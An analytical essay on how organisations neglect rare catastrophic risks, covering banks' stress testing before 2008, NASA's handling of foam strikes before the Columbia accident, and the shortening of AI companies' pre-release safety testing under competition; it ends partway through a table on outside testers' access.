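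By Haldane's figures, British share prices rose by 0.2% in an average month in the decade before the crisis, with a standard deviation of 4.1%. If monthly changes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), one month in a hundred is at least 2.33 standard deviations worse than average, which means a fall of about 9.4% or more (2.33 × 4.1, less 0.2). A fund with £100 million in British shares would therefore have a one-month VaR at 99% of £9.4 million.

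VaR does not measure how bad the hundredth month will be. In October 1987, only twenty years earlier, British shares fell by 6.5 of these standard deviations, which would have cost the fund about £26 million. Under the model, a month like that should happen about once in two billion years. In September 1720, when the South Sea bubble burst, shares fell by 12.7 standard deviations, which would have cost more than half the fund.

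A risk manager who checked the model against recent months would have found that it worked. Those months also seemed typical, because the standard deviation of monthly share price changes was 4.1% both in the calm decade and in a record going back three centuries. But kurtosis, which rises when a few very large moves account for much of the variation, was 16 times higher in the long record.

The British economy was unusually calm in the decade to 2007, when the standard deviation of output growth was 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.7 in the record since 1857. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, required many banks to test themselves against a recession of the kind that comes once in 25 years. In *Stress testing*, a presentation by an FSA official, Brough (2008) stressed that "once in 25 years" set how severe the scenario should be. The largest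 fall in output in the 25 years before 2007 was 1.4%, while the average 1-in-25-year fall across the long record was 3.8%. A bank that relied on recent history could therefore meet the requirement by testing against a recession less than half as deep as the long record implied.

Twenty-five years is too short a sample for judging the risk of a severe recession, even if those years are not unusually calm. If each year independently has a 1-in-25 chance of such a recession, about 36% of 25-year periods will not contain one.

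Haldane also calculated VaR for several large British banks from their own share prices, using data up to July 2007. When he added the crisis months and applied the same method, the figures rose by almost 60% on average and more than doubled for some banks. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said that his bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, even a daily loss of 7.26 standard deviations should occur only about once in the age of the universe, and Haldane offered the simpler explanation that "the model was wrong".

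### How banks forgot

The banks chose to use ten years of data when three centuries were available. Haldane attributes this choice partly to disaster myopia, an idea he took from *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (Guttentag and Herring, 1986). Guttentag and Herring derive it from two mental shortcuts. First, people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so a disaster seems less likely as it recedes into the past. Second, managers have limited attention, so they treat a probability as zero once it seems low enough.

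Guttentag and Herring were writing about the debt crisis of 1982. Between 1920 and 1930, investors in the United States bought about eight hundred issues of foreign bonds, and none suffered a major default in those years. By 1937, 84% of the bonds were in some degree of default. Four decades later, most of the bankers who remembered this had gone, and American banks were again lending heavily abroad. Interest rates on loans to Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay in the late 1970s implied that lenders thought default was becoming less likely. When the crisis broke in 1982, eight of the ten largest American banks had each lent more than their equity to five countries that were struggling to pay.

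A banker who does remember the last shock may not be able to act on that knowledge. Suppose a shock comes once in 25 years on average and destroys a quarter of a bank's loans. A careful bank must charge an extra percentage point of interest every year to cover this. A rival that has forgotten the last shock can charge less and take the careful bank's customers. There is about a 66% chance that no shock will come in the next ten years, and by then the careful bank may have changed its policy or closed.

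Haldane admits that the calm years also had too much influence on the tests the authorities required. He notes that the last three systemic crises, in 1987, 1998 and 2007, came about ten years apart, and suggests that perhaps a risk manager's memory lasts no longer than that. Three crises are too few to support this idea.

The theory is hard to test. Guttentag and Herring concede that nobody can prove a bank took too much risk, even after it fails, because nobody knows the true probability of a shock. They look instead for symptoms, such as a bank's failure to collect the information it would need to judge the danger. They also point out that when shocks are very far apart, someone who updates their beliefs correctly will behave much like someone who forgets. This applies to the students in the clicking experiments who had never seen the rare loss. The banks had less excuse because they could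 have looked up the long record.

### Losses that come from other banks

Even a bank that remembered past crises perfectly would have struggled to run the right test, because many of its losses depended on what happened to other banks. Economists call such effects network externalities. To judge whether a borrower is safe, a bank needs to know who owes the borrower money, and who owes money to those debtors.

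Banks also assumed that their investments would not all fail together. If two loans each have a 1-in-20 chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail 1 time in 400. The chance of losing both rises to 1 in 20 if the same event would cause both to fail. Haldane shows that the prices of very different assets began to move together during the crisis, so spreading money among them gave less protection than banks' models implied. When he recalculated British banks' VaR assuming that other banks were in trouble at the same time, the median bank's VaR rose by about 40%.

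No bank could have foreseen the effects of the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, in September 2008 without a map of the whole financial system, which even the authorities did not have. But some of the missing information was inside the banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision describes lenders cutting back on risky American mortgages while traders in securities backed by the same loans remained optimistic. A stress test covering the whole firm would have brought the two groups together, but most banks did not run one.

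### Why nobody showed management a severe test

Some years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the FSA began a series of seminars with financial firms about their stress tests. At the first meeting, the officials asked which scenarios the firms routinely used, and the firms described very modest ones. The officials asked why. Haldane, who remembered the meeting well, had expected the firms to cite short memories or the difficulty of modelling other banks.

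One of the bankers said the reason was simpler, and that individuals and teams had "absolutely no incentive" to run severe tests and show them to management. This was because, if a shock that severe came, they would very likely lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs. The authorities would also have to step in to save the bank and others in the same trouble. The other bankers looked at their shoes, and the officials were aghast.

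Suppose that preparing for a 1-in-25-year shock would reduce a trading team's profit, and therefore its bonus, by a tenth every year. The team would get a smaller bonus in 24 years out of 25, and in the year of the shock it would get no bonus whether it had prepared or not. A test that might lead management to insist on preparation can therefore only cost the team money. Staff who expect to change jobs within a few years have even less reason to want such a test.

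Expecting a government rescue takes away a bank's own reason to prepare. A government can announce that it will let a reckless bank fail, but bankers know it will probably change its mind if the failure would bring down other banks. The incentive to prepare is therefore weakest at the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Guttentag and Herring add that banks have a reason to take the same risks as their rivals, since a government is more likely to help when they are all in trouble at once.

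Risk managers, whose job was to object to excessive risk, had little power. In a boom, a bank's accounts show the profit from a loan officer's work but mostly don't show the value of limiting the bank's exposure. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision found that risk managers at many banks had struggled to win senior management's support for testing more severe scenarios. Boards and executives often dismissed extreme scenarios as implausible.

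The seminar story is a single remark, retold after the event had proved it right, but the regulator found something similar more widely. In a December 2008 consultation paper, it said that managers had felt able to handle moderate shocks themselves "while public authorities would step in during market-wide, severe scenarios", according to *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, a trade press report.

In October 2006, well before the crisis, the Financial Services Authority wrote to the chief executives of large firms that it had been "struck by how mild" some of the firm-wide scenarios were (*Stress Testing Thematic Review*, 2006). *Banks should improve stress testing, says UK FSA* quotes its complaint that few firms had looked for a scenario that might force them even to cut their dividend. At that point the regulator suspected honest error. It warned that managers might be underestimating the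 chance of severe events or overestimating their own ability to cope, according to *FSA warns of complacency in stress testing*.

### A trade that earns money until it fails

Before 2008, banks and insurers took some risks that earned a small, steady income but on rare occasions could cause an enormous loss. Haldane's example is selling a put option, a contract that works like insurance against a fall in share prices. The buyer pays the seller a premium at the start, and if the market falls below an agreed level, called the strike, the seller must pay the difference.

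Suppose that in June 2007 someone sold a five-year put on the FTSE 100, the main index of large British companies, with a strike 40% below the market. The seller would have to pay only if the index fell by more than 40%, which seemed unlikely, so the premium was small. By February 2009 the index had fallen to about the strike. The seller did not owe anything yet, but the contract had more than three years to run and any further fall would be expensive. Hedging against that would have locked in a loss of roughly 60 times the premium.

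About half of that loss came from misjudging how widely share prices can swing. Haldane calculated that sellers who relied on the calm decade would have underpriced options with a strike at the current market level by around 45%, and options with a strike 50% below it, which cover a rarer disaster, by nearly 90%.

A hypothetical trading desk shows how such a trade appears in the accounts. The desk earns £1 million a year by selling protection of this kind, then loses 60 times its annual income. Everything except the sixty-fold loss is invented, and for simplicity each contract lasts one year.

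| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit (£ million) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −60 |
| Total so far (£ million) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | −51 |

For nine years this is a model business that makes the same profit every year. If the traders receive a tenth of the profit as a bonus, they have collected £900,000 by the end of year nine, and they keep it unless their contracts say otherwise.

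The trade is worth making only if the big loss comes less than once in 61 years on average. If it comes once in 25 years, the desk loses about £1.4 million a year on average while reporting a profit in 24 years out of 25. Nine good years are too few to show that the loss is rare enough, since by the reasoning behind the rule of three they are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 28%. If the model puts the chance of the big loss below 1% a year, the one-year VaR at 99% shows no loss. In the first year, a stress test that assumed a 40% fall in share prices would have shown the £60 million loss, without anyone having to estimate how likely the fall was.

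American International Group (AIG), a large insurer, did something similar with debt. Its financial products unit in London sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller collects a regular fee and pays out if a borrower defaults. According to *The Demise of AIG*, the unit's revenue rose from $737 million in 1999 to $3.26 billion in 2005, and its share of AIG's operating income rose from 4.2% to 17.5%. In August 2007 the unit's Joseph Cassano told investors that it was hard to imagine a reasonable scenario in which it would lose even $1 on its swaps on mortgage-backed debt. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) quotes the remark as an example of mistaken belief.

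AIG's models estimated how often the debts underlying its swaps would default, but not the collateral it might have to hand over. Conversable Economist's *Revisiting the AIG Bailout* (2015) explains that the swaps required AIG to give its customers collateral when the risk of default rose, even if nobody had defaulted. According to press reporting quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *The Fall of AIG*, AIG did not apply effective models of those collateral demands until the second half of 2007, long after it had sold the swaps.

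The demands for collateral helped bring AIG to the point of collapse in September 2008, and the American government rescued it. In *AIG in Hindsight*, McDonald and Paulson (2015) estimate that AIG lost more than $30 billion on swaps covering property-backed debt and at least $21 billion in a separate securities-lending business. AIG had apparently believed that the property-backed investments would pay in full, but they didn't, so it was also wrong about the danger it had modelled.

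### Tests run for the regulator

Closer to the crisis, the Bank of England and the FSA asked banks to run a common scenario through their models. The scenario resembled the recession that Britain was entering by the time of Haldane's speech, so it was about the most obvious test a bank could have run. Some banks found it difficult and said that they did such an exercise only once a year, to prepare for the international Basel II capital rules, and that a new test would take months.

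Haldane concluded that these banks were using stress tests to manage the regulator, not to manage risk in any meaningful way. He called this practice "regulatory camouflage".

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision gives some support to a less damning explanation, that banks' computers were too slow. It found that many banks could not quickly add up what they were owed across their departments. But it also found that some banks ran their tests as a mechanical exercise, and that in others the risk department worked alone and the business departments did not find its results credible. A bank that relied on its tests would have had a strong reason to buy better computers.

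Among the banks heavily exposed to the crisis, those that came through comparatively well had senior managers who took an active interest in stress tests and used the results in major decisions. It is hard to know how much the tests helped, since managers who pay attention to them are probably careful in other ways.

The requirement itself may have made the problem worse. Under the rules that Brough described, a bank had to show that it could meet its capital requirements in a 1-in-25-year recession, and it had little to gain from showing what would happen in a worse one. The regulator had discussed another approach as early as 2005. In a reverse stress test, the bank starts from its own failure and works backwards to the events that could cause it. The regulator recommended that firms do this in December 2008, three months after Lehman's bankruptcy. (Since the crisis, supervisors have run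 severe tests of their own.)

### Did the bankers believe what they said?

We would expect bankers who knowingly gambled with other people's money to have protected their own. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, checked whether the heads of nearly a hundred American banks had done so. The median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times his total pay for 2006. More than three-quarters reported no share sales during the crisis, and none reported a transaction to hedge their holdings. By the end of 2008, they had lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares. The median loss was $5.1 million, because a few very large losses raised the average.

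The comparison between banks is even stronger evidence against blaming bonuses. Banks whose chief executives stood to gain or lose the most from the share price did worse in the crisis. A bank one standard deviation higher on this measure had returns 9.6 percentage points lower. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses did not tend to do worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the chief executives took risks that they wrongly expected to benefit shareholders.

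Executives' losses at the end of a boom have to be weighed against their earlier gains. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) added up what the top five executives at Lehman and at Bear Stearns, another investment bank that collapsed in 2008, had taken out since 2000. The Bear Stearns team received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and sales of shares and options, having started the period with holdings worth roughly $800 million. The Lehman team received about $1 billion, having started with roughly $600 million. The head of Bear Stearns lost over $900 million on paper between the share price's peak and the bank's sale, but his team came out well ahead overall. Two banks are a small sample, and Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, or they would have sold everything.

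The people closest to the mortgages do not seem to have foreseen the crash either. Cheng and colleagues searched public records for the homes bought and sold by people who had attended the mortgage securities industry's largest conference in 2006. These were mid-level managers whose work was to understand the mortgage market. If they had expected a crash, they could have sold their second homes or at least not bought any, but they bought second homes and moved to more expensive houses during the boom. They did significantly worse on property than the two comparison groups, lawyers and analysts of unrelated companies. The records did not show everything they owned, so some may have hedged in other ways.

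This is good evidence that most bankers were sincere, but it does not show that they had checked whether they were right. Someone who never runs a severe test can sincerely believe their bank is safe and keep a large shareholding in it. More than twenty years before the crisis, Guttentag and Herring argued that pay based on short-term results discourages managers from gathering information that might correct their disaster myopia. A severe stress test provides that kind of information.

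The shareholding figures measure only how closely chief executives' interests matched those of shareholders, and shareholders can themselves gain from risks if lenders and taxpayers bear part of the loss. An executive with a large shareholding might therefore take more of those risks, which would fit the finding that such executives' banks did worse. The banker at the seminar was talking about individuals and teams lower in the bank, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz did not have data on their pay.

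Bankers probably took the risks mostly because they sincerely misjudged them, while incentives explain more of why so few looked for evidence that they were wrong. A board that called a severe scenario implausible may have believed it, and may also have found the belief convenient, so the evidence cannot cleanly separate the two explanations.

### How far AI companies resemble the banks

Some of the same incentives exist at AI companies. An employee who is paid partly in shares and sells some after each successful launch keeps the money even if a later model causes a disaster, as Bear Stearns executives kept theirs. Staff who work on rare dangers can't easily point to profits they made, and a fast-growing company may listen to them less. OpenAI's decision in 2024 to disband its team working on controlling superhuman AI is consistent with this, though one reorganisation is weak evidence.

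The bailout has only a partial equivalent for AI companies. As with banks, other people would bear most of the loss, but a government can't undo a pandemic the way it can repay a bank's depositors. Imitating one another also gives the companies some protection, because one that reports no human uplift trial on its flagship model does not stand out when none of its rivals reports one either.

Bank boards dismissed extreme scenarios, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies talk about them in public and pay for tests of some of them. Disaster myopia, in the strict sense of forgetting past disasters, cannot be their problem because there has been no AI catastrophe to forget. A stress test can help a bank prepare for a recession but cannot prevent one, while an AI developer that finds a dangerous capability before release can hold the model back. This makes a good AI test more valuable,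 but it also means that the company can lose a product because of a bad result.

The largest difference is in the data. Haldane could show that the banks' scenarios were too mild because he had figures for British output since 1857 and for share prices since about 1700. Nobody can make that comparison for AI. Guttentag and Herring argue that centuries of records give good estimates for a flood plain, where the land and climate stay the same, but that an economy changes between one shock and the next. AI changes faster than the economy, so neither critics nor developers can prove whether a developer's scenarios are severe enough.

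Unlike value at risk (VaR), a reverse stress test can be used without a record of losses. An AI developer could start by supposing that investigators have traced an outbreak to its model, then work backwards through the safeguards that must have failed. The developer would still need someone on staff with a reason to show management the result.

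## The space shuttle Columbia and the impact test done after the accident

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003 with seven astronauts aboard. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers at NASA, the American space agency, asked for photographs of the wing to look into possible damage while there was still time to act, but managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February, as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, hot air entered the wing through a hole and the shuttle broke up, killing everyone aboard.

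The independent Columbia Accident Investigation Board spent nearly seven months on its investigation. Its *Report Volume I* (2003) gives as much weight to NASA's history and habits as to the foam. Unlike the banks, which had gone years without a severe shock, NASA had plenty of feedback. Debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight, and because the damaged shuttles had all returned, managers concluded that foam was harmless.

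### How foam became a maintenance problem

The external tank held liquid hydrogen at −253 °C. Without insulation, ice would have formed on the tank and could have broken off during launch and damaged the shuttle. NASA also originally required that the tank shed no debris, and designers assumed that only tiny fragments would hit the shuttle's heat shield. On the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have struggled to clear Columbia for flight if they had known this would happen.

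NASA kept flying without ever solving the problem of foam coming off the tank. Photographs show foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and shuttles returned with an average of 143 pits in their tiles. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam that workers shaped by hand around a fitting between the tank and the shuttle. The ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, including Columbia's last. In 1992 a piece about 26 by 10 inches came off and caused the largest area of tile damage NASA had seen.

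After an anomaly like this, NASA was supposed to fix the problem or show that it was not dangerous before the next launch. When the ramp first lost foam, in 1983, NASA repaired the tiles and closed the case without dealing with the cause. In 1992 one office called the foam an "accepted flight risk" and another said it was not a safety issue. Staff came to treat foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, one that affected how long a shuttle needed in the workshop between flights.

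In October 2002, three months before Columbia's launch, the ramp lost another large piece of foam, which gouged the insulation on one of the booster rockets. For the first time, managers did not classify a known ramp loss as an anomaly. They asked for an explanation of the cause but set the deadline after the next launch, then moved it until after Columbia's flight. To justify the next launch, the manager responsible for the tank argued in slides that foam had never done dangerous damage in 112 flights.

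NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not shed foam on that launch. Its sample began just after the previous known foam loss, which excluded three earlier ones, and included the right-hand ramp, which had no observed foam losses. The Board estimated that the ramp actually shed foam on about one flight in ten.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote a book about the earlier loss of the shuttle Challenger, calls this process the normalisation of deviance. An organisation starts with a standard, such as a tank that sheds no foam. When something violates the standard, engineers examine it and decide that they can tolerate it this time. After the next flight returns safely, the tolerated event becomes the standard for judging later ones. NASA called problems within its previous experience "in-family". Engineers can have a plausible argument for each step, so the standard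 can slip far without anyone acting recklessly.

This differs from the bankers' disaster myopia, because NASA's staff saw foam damage constantly, and its familiarity reassured them.

### A damage model far outside its range

On the second day of the flight, the group that reviewed launch films noticed the strike. No camera had a clear view of the impact, and one that might have helped was out of focus because NASA had not maintained the lens properly. In a later case study, NASA (2011) estimated that the piece of foam was 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide, and that it was tumbling at least 18 times a second.

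Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a team to assess the damage. They used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deep a hole a piece of debris will make in a tile:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ₁^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, and L and d are the length and diameter of the debris. V is the debris's speed at right angles to the surface, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the densities of the debris and the tile, and S is the tile's compressive strength. Engineers devised the original formula in 1966 to estimate damage from tiny meteoroids, and later adapted it to tiles using impact tests.

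The debris in those tests had a volume of at most 3 cubic inches, slightly more than a golf ball. The team modelled the Columbia foam as a piece of 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. Its diameter of 6 inches was also three times the largest the formula was meant for.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this because the formula had overestimated damage in the tests with small debris and did not account for the tile's denser bottom layer. A similar formula, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with small pieces of ice, covered the reinforced carbon panels on the front edge of the wing. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees. In the one scenario where the foam hit a panel, the angle was 21 degrees. The team judged that the panel would hold, on the grounds that foam is less dense than ice.

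Both formulas had produced alarming results, and the engineers discounted them each time. They were right that the results were unreliable, but formulas used so far outside their range could have underestimated the damage as well as overestimated it. The engineers needed to inspect the wing to find out.

### Three requests for a photograph

The military had telescopes and satellites that might photograph Columbia in orbit, and NASA staff made three requests for pictures. The head of the film group made the first on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance made the second, and Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the damage team, sent the third in an email that asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

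Two managers contacted the military in response to the first two requests. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, and NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the damage team. She later said publicly that she had not known its members wanted pictures.

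When the engineers heard that no pictures were coming, they discussed whether their need was "mandatory". Investigators later asked what that meant, and most of the engineers shrugged. The engineers needed pictures to assess the damage, but had to show serious damage to get them. The Board found that managers had reversed NASA's usual rule by asking engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

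Ham was also responsible for the next launch, which NASA would have to delay if foam turned out to be dangerous. She reread the October slides and told her boss that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". Her questions about the strike mostly concerned whether that launch could go ahead. She had already told a meeting that there was "not much we can do about" the strike during Columbia's flight.

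At the Board's request, NASA later examined whether it could have saved the crew. Workers could have prepared another shuttle, Atlantis, by 10 February without skipping any tests, and Columbia's crew could have made their air-purifying supplies last until 15 February. The Board called this rescue "challenging but feasible". Everything would have had to go right, and four more astronauts would have had to launch with a tank that could shed foam in the same way. Managers had decided against getting pictures of Columbia in orbit without working out whether a rescue was possible or what it would risk.

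### Firing foam at a wing

After the accident, many people at NASA still doubted that foam could break a carbon panel. The Board had the question tested at the Southwest Research Institute, which had used a gas-powered gun to study bird strikes on aircraft. Technicians adapted the gun to fire a 1.67-pound block of foam at a mock-up of the wing's front edge.

The impact tests began with fibreglass panels from Enterprise, a prototype that had never flown in space. The first carbon panel tested, which had flown 30 missions on the shuttle Discovery, developed a 5.5-inch crack. That crack would probably not have let in enough hot air to cause serious damage unless it grew.

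The decisive test took place on 7 July 2003, according to Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003). The target was a panel from Atlantis, in the position where investigators believed the foam had hit Columbia. The foam struck it at 777 feet per second (about 530 miles per hour) and made a hole roughly 16 by 17 inches.

The foam block carried about 15,700 foot-pounds of energy, while the original design required the heat shield to withstand only 0.006 foot-pounds. The panels were much tougher than required, which may help explain why engineers trusted them. But meeting the requirement did not show that the panels could survive a piece of foam this size, because the requirement was based on the assumption that nothing of the kind would hit the shuttle.

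Before the accident, the most expensive part of such a test would have been the panel. The material is so brittle that investigators could use each panel only once, and NASA had too few spares, though it could have started with the old fibreglass panels. The test also needed a mock-up, sensors and a lot of computer modelling. All this would have been expensive for what NASA regarded as a maintenance problem, but very little compared with losing a shuttle and its crew.

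NASA had come fairly close to running the test in 1999, when the same institute fired small pieces of foam at single tiles. Nobody tried larger pieces, because engineers did not believe any could hit the shuttle. By then NASA knew that the ramp had shed large pieces on three flights, and that one of those pieces had caused the record damage of 1992.

A bigger budget might not have changed this. Once NASA treated foam loss as a maintenance issue, nobody was responsible for finding out how much damage the largest piece could do. NASA had no process for updating its analysis of a hazard when something unexpected happened. The safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding, so they had reason to be careful about challenging it. Managers were also under pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters had sent them a screen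 saver that counted down to the date. If a test had made a hole in a panel, launches would probably have stopped until NASA found a fix. Like the traders who avoided severe stress tests, the people who could have ordered the impact test had little to gain from a bad result.

### What 87 safe flights could establish

Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber O-ring seal failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA then flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle before Columbia's last flight. By the rule of three, that record was compatible, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate as high as 3.4%, or one in 29 flights.

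A much lower risk would also have fitted the record. If the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, 87 safe flights in a row would happen about 42% of the time. NASA's managers could not have learned from this run alone whether the shuttle was very safe or they had just been lucky.

Before the Columbia accident, the physicist Richard Feynman had found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. He reported this in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident. He pointed out that if the risk were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

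NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Two losses are too few to establish the true rate precisely, and the risk must have changed as NASA modified the shuttle, but two losses in 135 flights effectively rule out the managers' figure.

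Engineers disagreed about the risk. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer estimated the risk of failure at 1 in 10,000, those at one NASA centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The higher estimates were better grounded in experience. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that a mature design with carefully chosen parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

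Feynman also explained how to judge a risk before a disaster happens. If the true risk were 1 in 100,000, almost every flight would be perfect. Unexpected wear, cracks and leaks are a sign that the risk is much higher, and they occur often enough to count.

NASA had looked at such signs and drawn the opposite conclusion. On an earlier flight, hot gas had burned a third of the way through an O-ring's radius. An experiment had shown that the ring would fail only if it was cut three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. He found that NASA had also reclassified cracks in the engines' turbine blades as a maintenance problem. NASA later did the same with foam.

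### Why near misses reassure people

How people judge near misses may help to explain why the warning signs had so little effect. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. People rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one who failed.

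An organisation that promotes people based on outcomes will reward those who take risks and avoid harm by luck. On a shuttle flight in October 2002, foam hit a booster and missed the wing, and nobody's career suffered.

A second set of experiments tested how people respond to news of a near miss. Students operated a simulated Mars rover, with estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged, and earned money based on how well they did. In one experiment, everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph describing near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to a drop in the risk people feel, which they distinguish from the risk people calculate.

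Foam losses that did no harm are some reason for reassurance. Suppose a manager thinks a large piece of foam has either a 1% or a 20% chance of destroying a shuttle, and considers the two equally likely. The average is 10.5%. NASA knew of four harmless losses from the ramp before Columbia's launch, which should lower the manager's estimate to about 6.7%. That is still far too high to treat foam loss as only a repair problem. The calculation also leaves out any evidence of how close each loss came to causing a disaster.

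*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks after a near miss when they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. The same facts can support either interpretation, so a good deal depends on who writes the report, including at AI companies that receive warnings from their own systems.

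NASA had nearly lost a shuttle this way in 1988, when debris from a booster hit Atlantis and knocked off a tile. A thick aluminium plate for an antenna happened to cover the metal beneath it, and the mission's commander later said that without the plate, hot gas might have burned through. NASA changed the booster material that had come off and closed the case. A report that began with the plate might have led NASA to ask what would happen if debris hit somewhere else.

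### One hazard among thousands

Investigators who already know which part failed will always find warnings about it. The shuttle programme's list of critical items contained 5,396 hazards, 4,222 of them in the most serious class, and NASA could not have run a special test for each. There must also have been memos about other parts that would look just as damning if those parts had failed.

Two minutes after a shuttle launched, small explosive charges split the large bolts that held the boosters to the tank, and metal domes caught the loose halves. NASA had approved the domes on the basis of 24-year-old tests of a different design. When the Columbia investigators tested the current design, one dome failed at 44,000 pounds of force, less than the 46,000 pounds a bolt could exert. The Board concluded that the domes probably had nothing to do with the accident. If a dome failure had destroyed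 a shuttle, people would now be asking why nobody had tested the current design, and the foam might get little attention.

The objection is serious, but NASA did have evidence for ranking foam above most of the list. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that tile failures would destroy a shuttle on about 1 flight in 1,000, and attributed 40% of that risk to debris, or 1 flight in 2,500. If the total risk was 1 in 100, the 4,222 critical items would each have accounted for an average of about 1 loss in 422,000 flights, making debris about 170 times as dangerous as the average item. The study rested on limited data and simplified assumptions, but even a tenfold error would not have changed the conclusion. NASA praised the work but, in the Board's view, never made full use of it.

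Foam shedding violated a written requirement on flight after flight, and the pieces were sometimes large. A search of the existing launch films would have shown how often the ramp shed foam. When the Board requested that search after the accident, the search found two losses that NASA had missed.

It is harder to show that NASA should have chosen the test that mattered. The 1990 study was about tiles, and nearly all the known damage was to tiles. In 1992 a shuttle returned with two gouges in a carbon panel, but NASA attributed them to debris in orbit, and laboratory tests never established the source. A careful manager with money for one series of tests might well have spent it on tiles. A manager who chose to test carbon instead, with only one panel to spare, might have produced just a crack, as investigators did with the panel from Discovery, and found the result reassuring.

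The objection that managers could not have picked out the foam from thousands of possible hazards carries much less weight for the period after Columbia reached orbit, because the foam had already hit the wing. Taking a photograph would have meant turning the wing towards the camera, which would have interrupted the crew's experiments. The Board found no sign that anyone had checked how good the picture would be, and nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could see.

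## AI testing periods under competitive pressure

To protect a launch date the agency had set for itself, NASA's managers put off explaining why the shuttle's fuel tank shed foam. AI companies also set their own launch dates, but they know that a rival may release a similar model within weeks. Most catastrophe testing has to happen after a model is nearly finished and before it launches, so every extra week of testing gives a competitor a chance to launch first.

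### From six months to less than a week

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, saying it had spent six months making the model safer. It had no close competitor at the time. By May 2024 it had several, and it launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risk into about a week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

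In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with its newest models. A GPT-4 tester told the paper that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating its tests, and its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

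Both stories relied heavily on anonymous sources, but OpenAI did not deny the shorter schedules and defended them. Its defence is partly reasonable, because a company that has already written several hundred virology questions can put them to a new model in an afternoon. But automation only speeds up tests that people have already thought of, and it might not have found what GPT-4's testers took two months to find.

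Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. Google said that it had tested the model before release and would publish full documentation once the model was generally available. For those three weeks, nobody outside the company could check whether the tests had been rushed, though the delay does not show that they were.

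### How long outside testers get now

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked companies what was the longest continuous period of access that any external evaluator had before release. The clearest figures for 2026 come from METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do on their own.

| Model | Year | Whose access | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Longest of any outside tester | 2 to 3 weeks |
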